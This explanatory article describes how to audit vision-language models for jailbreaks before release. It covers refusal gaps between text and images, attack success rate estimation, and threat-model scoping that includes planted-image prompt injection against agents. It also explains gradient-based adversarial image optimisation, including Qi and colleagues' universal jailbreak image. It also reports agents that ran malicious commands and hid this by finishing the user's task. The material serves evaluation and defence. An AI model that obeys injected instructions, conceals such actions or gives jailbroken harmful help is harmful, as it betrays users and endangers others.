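# Jailbreak attacks as a way to audit vision-language models before release

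## What a multimodal jailbreak audit is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to add up receipts, explain charts and describe photographs. Developers also train them to refuse certain requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and instructions for real-world harm among the things its models should not produce. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training or safeguards should prevent. With a VLM, that input can include a picture, and sometimes the picture is what gets the model to answer instead of refusing.

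An audit looks for jailbreak inputs before the model is released. Auditors, who may work for the developer or outside it, attack the model, record its answers, estimate how easily it fails, and give the results to whoever decides whether to release it.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most large VLMs have a vision encoder, a connecting layer (often called a "projector") and a language model. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, say 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). It then mixes information between the vectors, so that the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the dog around it. The resulting vectors are visual tokens, the counterpart of the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

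The connecting layer converts those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. *BtsPruner* (2026), a paper on running VLMs more cheaply, lists the usual designs: a single linear map, a small neural network, or a module that extracts a summary of the image through a set of learned queries. After that the language model has one sequence in front of it, part picture and part text, and it predicts the answer a token at a time:

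p(answer | image, prompt) = p(y₁ | v, x) · p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt text, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the answer tokens. Training scores the model only on the text it predicts, not on the visual tokens, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes.

In Gemma 4, for example, the 31-billion-parameter model has a 550-million-parameter vision encoder, and a setting caps each image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version has no vision encoder and instead multiplies raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels by one large matrix. In both designs, the language model receives vectors that need not correspond to any word, which matters for refusals.

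### How models learn to refuse, and why pictures get past it

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly after the main training run. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, including some that pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that these refusal examples often need to make up only about 5% of the training examples for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

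In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then favours answers that the second model scores highly. *RISA* (2026) describes two variants. In Constitutional AI, the model revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and AI-generated preferences replace human labels of harm. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and maximises helpfulness subject to a constraint on harmlessness. The choice of method affects the model's internals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals in three text models. None produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability and correctable with small edits.

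All of these methods teach a tendency from examples, and for VLMs the examples have been largely text. A VLM usually inherits its refusals from the language model inside it. As a result, the model's abilities extend to a new kind of input but its safety training does not, which *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) calls "mismatched generalization."

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap by counting refusals to 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark. Each request exists both as plain text and as text with an image.

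| Model | Refusals, text only (%) | Refusals, text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models failed to refuse the image versions simply because those versions were vaguer and the models misread them. Two separate judge models found the same intent in at least 97% of the harmful pairs, and when the four open models failed to refuse, about 92% of their answers dealt at least partly with the harmful request. Using text inputs alone, the researchers then found the direction in which each of those four models' internal state moves when it refuses. Pushing the internal state in that direction on harmless inputs with images produced refusals 68% to 92% of the time, while an equal push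 at right angles to it produced at most 18%. So the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present, but harmful inputs with images tend to fall short of its threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests crossed the threshold, compared with 43% of the image versions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched the language model in each of ten VLMs for individual neurons that cause refusals. For text, they found between 48 and 130 per model, and disabling them cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. For images, they found at most nine per model, and disabling those changed the same refusals by about one point.

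In Li and colleagues' behavioural tests, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time when the harmful request was in plain text, whatever image came with it. When the text was neutral and only the image carried the harm, models refused photographs and similar pictures 10% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, and pictures of written harmful requests 62% to 100% of the time. Models probably refuse the written requests more often because they read the words in the picture and respond as they would to harmful text. Early attacks relied on models failing to refuse requests written out in images, so an attack's success on older models is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. However, Li and colleagues chose requests that models reliably refuse as text, and the results may be less clear for borderline requests.

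Failure to see what is in the image seems to explain little of this. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one small detail, such as the colour of a traffic light when the question is whether to cross. Three VLMs wrongly judged the dangerous version safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of them the model answered correctly when asked directly about the detail. The information was lost between the image and the text after it. These were yes-or-no safety judgements with no attacker involved, so they bear on jailbreaks only by analogy. Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that mismatches between visual and linguistic representations come from the data and will persist in larger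 models, although they studied VLM errors in general and not refusals.

### Why an image is easier to optimise than a sentence

The images discussed so far have been ordinary ones. An attacker can also create an image to exploit a weakness specific to the visual channel.

Every step from pixel to answer is arithmetic, so someone who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value on the probability of a chosen output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of these values, each with 256 levels, which is fine enough to treat them as continuous. An optimiser adjusts all of them slightly at once, recomputes the gradient and repeats, thousands of times if necessary. Text is made of discrete tokens and can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the optimiser has to swap whole tokens and test the results.

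*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible image and text inputs for MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. An input image took up 32 tokens and allowed about 10^362,507 pixel patterns, whereas 32 tokens of text from a 10,000-word vocabulary allow 10^128. The larger space gives an attacker who can follow a gradient far more room to find an input that works, though it would not help one searching blindly.

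The same researchers compared the two attacks using the same objective. The text attack used roughly twelve times the computation and still did worse. On requests about violence and crime, their unrestricted adversarial image got harmful answers 84% of the time. The optimised text got them 24% of the time, less than the 50% recorded with an ordinary picture and no attack. The researchers cautioned that there is no proof that attacks through images must be easier, and that better methods for searching text could narrow the gap.

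One family of attacks uses gradient-optimised images, whose pixels software adjusts until the model becomes more compliant. Others show the harmful content openly in the image, such as a dangerous object or a written-out request, and pair it with innocent-looking text. Automated attackers are programs, usually language models, that send an attempt, read the answer and revise the attempt.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and audits

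People use these attacks for different purposes, and the words for the purposes blur into one another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs that everyone runs in the same way, which makes models comparable, but it becomes outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on one such set, made of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models do worse on it partly because the prompts targeted them. To test whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. On a separate fixed test that combines disallowed text with images, Astra generally did better than its predecessor.

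Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others exploit them, in order to protect its owner or the public. Red-teamers use whatever methods work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes their main aim as covering a system's entire "harm surface" and acknowledges that the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. The term's meaning also varies by employer. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks on technical weaknesses, while others stressed anticipating harmful content. Much of the work is now automated, using what *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes as an attack model, a target model and a judge model. The judge, which can also be a person or a simple classifier, decides whether an answer counts as a successful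 attack.

An audit starts from a choice between releasing the model, holding it back, and releasing it with more safeguards. That choice determines which failures matter, how much effort to assume attackers will make, and how sure the auditors need to be. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red teaming with wider testing. An audit does roughly that by combining a benchmark's fixed conditions with a red team's freedom to search for failures. Auditors also have to be clear about what they tested. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the product, so the results describe the model alone, and the product customers use is harder to jailbreak.

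### One failure, or a rate

Suppose an auditor finds an image that gets a detailed answer to a request the model should refuse, and a specialist confirms that the answer would help the requester. This single case is an existence proof, which is enough to refute the claim that the model never gives such help and to start work on a fix. It does not show how often further attempts would succeed.

A rate needs more machinery. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set it out formally. Start with a base request P, the plain harmful request. The attack transforms it, the model gives a response R, and the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With one attempt at each of n base requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is

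ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n

More generally, the attack success rate is the share of base requests for which the judge records a success within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that this number is an estimate. The auditor wants to know the probability of success over all the requests and conditions in the threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. The judge also only approximates the real criterion of harm, and it makes mistakes.

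Their comparison with medicine is a good one. If 65% of patients survive under a new treatment and 40% under the old, the new treatment isn't necessarily better, because one figure might cover two years and the other three. They argue that published jailbreak studies often make similarly weak comparisons between rates based on different definitions of success. A rate of zero also depends on its conditions, since it describes only the attacks that the auditors ran.

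### The steps in order

1. The auditors write down the decision at stake, the attacker they have in mind and the base requests they will test.
2. They choose attacks that such an attacker could mount. With the weights in hand they optimise images directly; without them they build images on another model, the surrogate, or use attackers that need only the target's answers.
3. They run the same requests with no image and with ordinary images, to learn whether the attack image caused the failure.
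4. A judge labels every answer, and people check a sample of the labels.
5. The auditors compute success rates and report the number of attempts and the uncertainty with them.
6. Where an attack failed, they find out whether the model resisted or the attack was weak.
7. The developer repairs what it can, the auditors attack again with knowledge of the repair, and the people responsible decide on the release.

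## Setting the scope: attacker, access and test requests

Before attacking a model, auditors write down what they want the success rate to measure. If they wait until they have seen the model's answers, they can raise or lower the rate by changing what counts as a success. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also places defining the objectives before running the tests and analysing the results.

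### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out the scope of an audit as a "probabilistic threat model", M = (s, D, C).

- s is the success criterion. For a base request P and a response R, s(R; P) equals 1 if the response is something the developer wants to prevent, and 0 otherwise. They call it an "oracle" because it stands for the verdict of an expert who applies the policy correctly, which auditors can rarely get for every answer.
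- D is a distribution of base requests. It fixes which harmful requests matter and how much weight each kind gets.
- C is the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Their definitions deal with text prompts, but they carry over to VLMs if the attack, τ, turns a base request into a prompt and an image together. With L for the system under test and one attempt per request, the quantity the auditors want is

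α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D and the attack run under C

Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. The ASR estimates α by using a finite list of requests in place of D and a judge in place of s. A longer list fixes the error from having too few requests, but not the errors that arise when the list doesn't resemble D, the judge's verdicts differ from s, or the auditors attacked under conditions other than C.

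Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about fraud and 40% of requests about weapons. A list split evenly between the two gives an ASR of 25%. If nine in ten of the requests that matter are about fraud and the rest are about weapons, α is 13%. The 25% is calculated correctly, but for a different D.

A model's safety score also depends on the test conditions. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 a score of 54% under text attacks and 97% under attacks that combined text and images. The two scores come from different attacks, so the gap isn't evidence that adding images makes the model safer.

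The success criterion has to be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is precise but has no connection to safety. "The model did not refuse" is a more realistic example of the same problem, because a model can answer without giving any real help.

### A malicious user or a planted image

In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who chooses both the text and the image and wants the harmful answer. But many VLMs now work as agents that read screenshots, forms and web pages for a user and operate other software. An honest user may then give the model an image made by a stranger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) calls an attack through such third-party content an indirect prompt injection and treats it separately from jailbreaks.

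*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model for planted images. The user sets a real task, such as reading a field from a form. The attacker controls only one image, can query the model but not look inside it, and wants it to do something specific and harmful, such as release private data or send a command to another program. The image has to pull the model away from the user's task, whereas in a jailbreak the user's own request is the harmful one. Several attacks that earlier papers had reported as effective did much worse when Chen and colleagues tried them under these conditions, although their own attack had some success against every VLM they tested. Auditors therefore can't estimate the success rate of planted images from that of jailbreaks, or vice versa.

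Planted-image tests also need strict rules about what the attacker can change, since an automated attacker may otherwise succeed by editing something that no outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues allowed GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, to change only a single tool response (what another program returns to the agent) or a few unprivileged files. They also limited the number of queries and used programs and language models to reject attacks that broke the rules.

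The success criterion changes too, because the harm may lie in what the agent does. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer and looked for verifiable consequences in the computer's environment. In some successful attacks, the agent ran a malicious command and then continued the user's task, so someone who read only the final answer could have missed the attack.

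A chatbot that reads only what its user uploads and can't take actions mainly needs testing against malicious users. An agent that handles other people's documents also needs testing against attacks placed in those documents.

### The bare model or the whole product

A developer can offer a model as a hosted product, which runs on the company's servers, or as an open-weight release, whose weights anyone can download. Auditors can test the model alone or the product with its safeguards on, and the right choice depends on what the developer wants to claim.

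*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three safety claims. "Inability" means that the system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards, "control" means that it can't do it with the safeguards in place, and "trustworthiness" means that it could do it but consistently won't. A jailbreak audit of the bare model gives evidence about trustworthiness, and an audit of the whole product gives evidence about control. A low attack success rate in either audit is poor evidence of inability, because a model that refuses may still be able to give the answer.

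The main test of a hosted product should cover the whole product, since that is what an attacker will face. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends listing every safeguard the developer plans to rely on, including those that keep malicious people from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes one such test. FAR.AI attacked four leading models with their protections on and estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", which it defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at over $14,000. For Grok 4.5, it estimated that $58 was enough to find universal jailbreaks for every domain tested.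 These estimates are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

Auditors of a hosted product should also test the bare model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the protections on a public product can hide what the model can do, and that query rate limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically significant result. The difference between the product's results and the bare model's also indicates how much harm would get through if a safeguard failed.

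An open-weight release requires testing both the bare model and modified versions of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer monitor use or recall the model, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also train the safeguards away and share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin of safety than for hosted models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models built to resist thousands of steps of further training. Tse and colleagues expect the largest models to be harder to alter, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill. Auditors can find out how hard a particular model is to alter by trying it and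 recording the cost.

If tampering is that easy, a jailbreak rate matters less for an open-weight release than it seems, because someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the refusals with a short training run and has little need for a jailbreak image. Image attacks still matter because businesses will build products on the model with its refusals in place, and their customers can download the same weights and optimise images against them. An open-weight audit should therefore measure what the model can do after tampering and, separately, how well the unaltered model withstands images optimised on its own weights.

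### Access and budget

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of model access. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to retrain the model.

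Access determines which attacks are possible. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 13 multimodal attacks by the access they require. The white-box attacks use gradients to optimise the image, sometimes along with the text. The black-box attacks put readable content in the image, rearrange images in ways that safety training didn't cover, or conceal the harmful intent, for example by splitting it between image and text.

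Access labels such as "black-box" are imprecise. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, but the attacker often sees token likelihoods, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access. It is safer for a scope to list exactly what the attacker can see and change.

The scope should also separate the attacker's access from the auditors'. An outsider attacking a hosted product normally has black-box access if the developer keeps the weights private. The auditors can have more access, and usually should, because they have less time than attackers will collectively have after release. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of open language model security, cites evidence that white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones. But a weakness found with gradients may be out of an outsider's reach, so the auditors need to report white-box and black-box attack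 success rates separately.

For outside auditors, access is also a matter of negotiation. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
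| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

By that guide, an audit meant to decide whether a model is released calls for AL3. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is consistent with this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's examples of adequate access for independent evaluators include gradients and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. In practice, evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

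The budget covers money, attempts, time and the length of each conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently by vulnerability when tested over several turns as well as in single prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the same EU code requires testing methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers. A budget of ten attempts therefore makes little sense if the expected attacker can make ten thousand.

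### Choosing requests that would really break the policy

The developer's usage policy is the natural starting point. The AI Security Institute suggests rewriting the policy's rules for users as requirements on the system. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. Auditors then need test requests that the model cannot fulfill without breaching the requirement.

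Public request sets differ in how their makers tried to ensure this. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench's makers had GPT-4 distil AI companies' policies into guidelines, wrote the requests by hand, and removed any with plausible innocent uses. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) reports that SafeBench's makers had GPT-4 write 500 questions on ten topics and then filtered them manually. Jia and colleagues had a language model write requests in 50 categories as questions, commands and statements, and they generated a picture for each request from its key words.

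None of these procedures guarantees a valid set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues published in 2024, ten for each of 16 types of policy violation. One of the supposedly harmful requests was about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Even with no attack, between 31% and 52% of the requests were counted as successes, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more were.

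They then compared all ten requests in the "political activities" category with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. That version prohibited, among other things, campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

| Verdict | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violation if answered | 1 | How to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages |
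| Borderline | 7 | Persuasive scripts for phoning constituents |
| Clearly not a violation | 2 | Policy proposals for a candidate's campaign |

Many of the requests began with "can you", which a model may take as a question about its abilities. Others left out details the model would need to produce anything targeted. When asked for the phone scripts, Llama 3 produced a generic template that was unlikely to persuade anyone. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading because most of the requests could be answered without clearly breaking the policy.

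Their own verdicts are somewhat debatable. They called two requests harmless partly because Llama 3 responded by asking for more details, but that describes one model's answer rather than the request. They acknowledge that a second turn might have led to a violation. A verdict on a request therefore holds only for a particular policy version and conversation length, and auditors should record both.

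Auditors can check a test request by writing down what a full answer would contain and asking someone who knows the policy to name the clause it would break. A second reviewer can do the same independently. If the reviewers disagree, the auditors can rewrite the request as a direct instruction with the missing details filled in, or move it to a borderline set whose success rate they calculate separately.

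Running the requests without an attack is another useful check. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, does this before its jailbreak tests because it needs requests that models normally refuse. If a model answers many of them, either the model is unsafe or the requests are harmless, and someone has to read the requests to find out which.

Dropping every request that the model answers without an attack changes D. The rate then measures how often an attack overturns a refusal and leaves out the harmful requests that need no attack. Removing easy cases has a similar effect. To save money, Ma and colleagues used an open model to filter out low-difficulty prompts from three text benchmarks and sampled 100 of the remaining prompts from each, so their scores on those benchmarks describe a harder mix than the original. The developer may also have trained on public sets, so auditors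 should include some requests they have written themselves and kept private.

### An example scope

Imagine a company that plans to launch a hosted assistant for small businesses. Customers upload scanned letters and invoices, ask questions about them, and can have the assistant draft emails. The company trained the model itself and keeps the weights private. It has to decide whether to launch the assistant in full, launch it without email drafting, or wait. Its one-page audit scope might read as follows.

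| | Dishonest customer | Dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get help with fraud | Turn the assistant against an honest customer |
| Controls | All text and images | One invoice image, but not the customer's question |
| Access | Black-box, through a paid account | Black-box, with a separate account for practice |
| System under test | Full product, then the bare model for comparison | Full product with email drafting on |
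| Budget | $500 in total; ten conversations per request, up to five turns each | $500 in total; 50 practice uploads per image, then one try on each of five unseen customer questions |
| Requests | 120: 48 on forging documents, 48 on payment fraud, 24 on identity theft | 60 planted tasks: 30 to reveal data from another document, 30 to put false bank details in an email |
| Success | At least one conversation gives specific, usable help that breaks a named policy clause | The answer or draft contains the private data or the false bank details |
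| Does not count | General information, or an answer too vague or wrong to use | A warning about the planted text, or a mention of it that leaves out the data or bank details |

The customer requests follow a 40:40:20 split, which the company took from abuse reports on an older text-only product. For the dishonest customer, α is the probability that a request drawn in those proportions gets usable help within ten conversations. For the dishonest supplier, α is the probability that one planted image works on one question the supplier hasn't seen. The auditors estimate this second probability from 300 tries. An average of the two would have no clear meaning.

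The page should also list what the auditors left out, such as stolen staff accounts and theft of the weights. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red teaming covers only the attackers its planners imagined, and therefore recommends monitoring the system after launch.

If the company published the weights instead, the audit would need a new scope. The dishonest customer could retrain the model and ignore the limit on conversations, so the auditors would have to test what the bare model can do once its refusals are gone. The dishonest supplier could optimise an invoice image on their own computer, without an account or a practice limit, then send it to any business that uses the model.

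## Optimising an image when the model's weights are available

Auditors who have a model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. To use this white-box attack as a measurement, they choose what an optimiser should aim for, limit how far it can change the image, and run it. They then count how often the finished image gets harmful answers to requests that weren't used in the optimisation. The count depends on the attack as well as the model, so it means little to someone who doesn't know how the attack works.

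### What the optimiser aims for

An optimiser needs a number to reduce. The auditors pick a small set of requests, q₁ to qₘ, and give each one a target response, t₁ to tₘ, which is text that a compliant model might produce. The optimiser then looks for

x* = the image x in B that minimises L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x, q₁) − log p(t₂ | x, q₂) − … − log p(tₘ | x, qₘ)

B is the set of images that the auditors allow. Each term is the loss for one target, and this loss is high when the model gives the target a low probability. Suppose a target has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%. The whole target then has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 9.2. If a change to the image raises each token's probability to 90%, the target's probability becomes 66% and the loss falls to 0.4. Only the pixels change, while the model's weights stay fixed.

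The loss is summed over many requests because an image optimised for one request may work only for that request. Lowering the loss for many requests at once requires a pattern that works across them, and such a pattern sometimes works on new requests too. An image that works for many requests is called a universal attack.

The target text is only a proxy for a harmful answer. A model can begin as if to comply and then refuse or write something useless. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the attack succeeded, and someone still has to judge the full answers.

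### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. In each round, the optimiser computes the gradient and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a step takes a value outside the allowed range, the optimiser moves it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the "projection". In symbols, one round is

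new x = Π( x − a · sign(∇L(x)) )

where ∇L(x) is the gradient, a is the size of the step and Π is the return to the allowed set B. An attacker who wants a classifier to make any mistake at all raises the loss of the correct answer. A jailbreak lowers the loss of a chosen answer, so the sign is reversed, but the method is otherwise the same.

Saving an optimised image rounds its pixel values, which can spoil the measurement. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the optimiser works with finer values. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, found that this rounding could break an attack. Auditors should therefore save the image, load it again and test that version, because the saved file is what an attacker would send.

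### The perturbation bound

The perturbation bound, written ε, is the most that any single pixel value may differ from its value in the starting image:

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Software usually rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, so papers write bounds as fractions of 255. With a bound of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The bound applies to each value separately, and any number of values can change. At 8/255 the altered picture still looks much like the original. An unrestricted attack has no such bound, and its images often look like coloured static.

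Whether a bound makes sense depends on the attacker. In the invoice example, the dishonest supplier has to send something that an honest customer will accept as an invoice, so a small bound is realistic. Alternatively, the auditors could let the supplier change any pixels within one small patch, such as a logo. The dishonest customer has nobody to deceive and can upload an image that looks like static, so a small bound would understate what this attacker can do.

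Auditors can also vary the bound to see how much change a model tolerates. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) did this with attacks that make small VLMs misdescribe a picture, for example by calling a tank an ambulance. Success generally rose with the bound. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small changes fairly well but became increasingly vulnerable to larger ones, so a test at a single small bound would have overstated its robustness. These attacks tested misdescription, and a model's tolerance for jailbreak images could be different.

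### A linear example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes too small to notice can have a large effect. It uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

A hypothetical model decides whether to refuse by computing a linear score s from the pixels, and refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. The average absolute weight is 0.001, so no single input affects the score much. On one harmful request the score is 2.94, so the refusal probability is 95%.

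The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the full bound. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

ε × average absolute weight × number of inputs = 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

The new score is about −1.8, and the refusal probability is about 14%.

| Bound | Fall in score | Refusal probability |
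|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 95% |
| 2/255 | 1.2 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 2.4 | 64% |
| 8/255 | 4.7 | 14% |
| 16/255 | 9.4 | 0.15% |

The attack's effect depends mostly on the number of inputs. With the same weights and a bound of 8/255, an image of 32 by 32 pixels would lower the score by only 0.1, and the model would still refuse more than 94% of the time.

The direction of each change matters just as much. If every weight has the same size and the attacker moves each input up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. When the attacker chooses the directions instead, the changes are no larger, but their effect is nearly 400 times greater. This is why a model can cope well with grainy photographs and still be easy to attack.

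### Where a real model differs

VLMs have no linear refusal score, but the refusal direction that Zhang and colleagues found inside four of them plays a somewhat similar role. A pixel affects it only through many nonlinear layers, so the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to the image. The optimiser therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. It can also get stuck at an image that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists.

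Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem was for small image classifiers. They restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of five pictures. The searches ended at many different images, but with very similar losses. The researchers acknowledged that a rare, much better solution could still exist. The result also may not hold for VLMs.

The linear toy model also has only one score to lower, which makes the attack look easier than it is. A universal image has to work for many requests, whose gradients may point in different directions. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for classifiers with many categories, where one set of changes usually can't line up with the weights of every category.

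The example does not show that every model with enough inputs must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent functions that resist small changes, although ordinary training does not favour such functions. Auditors can only find out how vulnerable a particular VLM is by attacking it.

### The founding result

The paper by Qi and colleagues, cited earlier for its comparison of image and text attacks, was also the first to demonstrate a universal jailbreak image. Carlini and colleagues attacked aligned models with adversarial inputs in the same year but did not emphasise universality.

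Qi and colleagues used a simpler version of the general objective above, without requests. They collected 66 insulting sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and optimised an image to make the model more likely to produce them. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests that were not used in the optimisation, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and read the answers themselves. The table shows how often the model gave the harmful content.

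| Type of request | Ordinary image | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 70.0% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 87.3% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The image made the model more willing to help with disinformation and crime, which is surprising because none of the 66 sentences dealt with either. The researchers compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. On this account, the image moved the model into a generally harmful mode, with the sentences serving as examples of it. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers don't test it against others.

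The attack also worked on two more models. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the strongest images raised the share of toxic outputs as follows:

| Model | Ordinary image | Strongest image |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA, with Llama 2 | 9.2% | 52.3% |

The LLaVA result is the most informative, because Llama 2 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and was much less prone to harmful output to begin with. These figures come from an automatic toxicity classifier, though, and a toxic sentence isn't the same as useful help with a crime. The 40 hand-checked requests are closer to what an audit needs, but the sample is small, and MiniGPT-4 already complied with many of them when given an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept.

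### Controlling other behaviours

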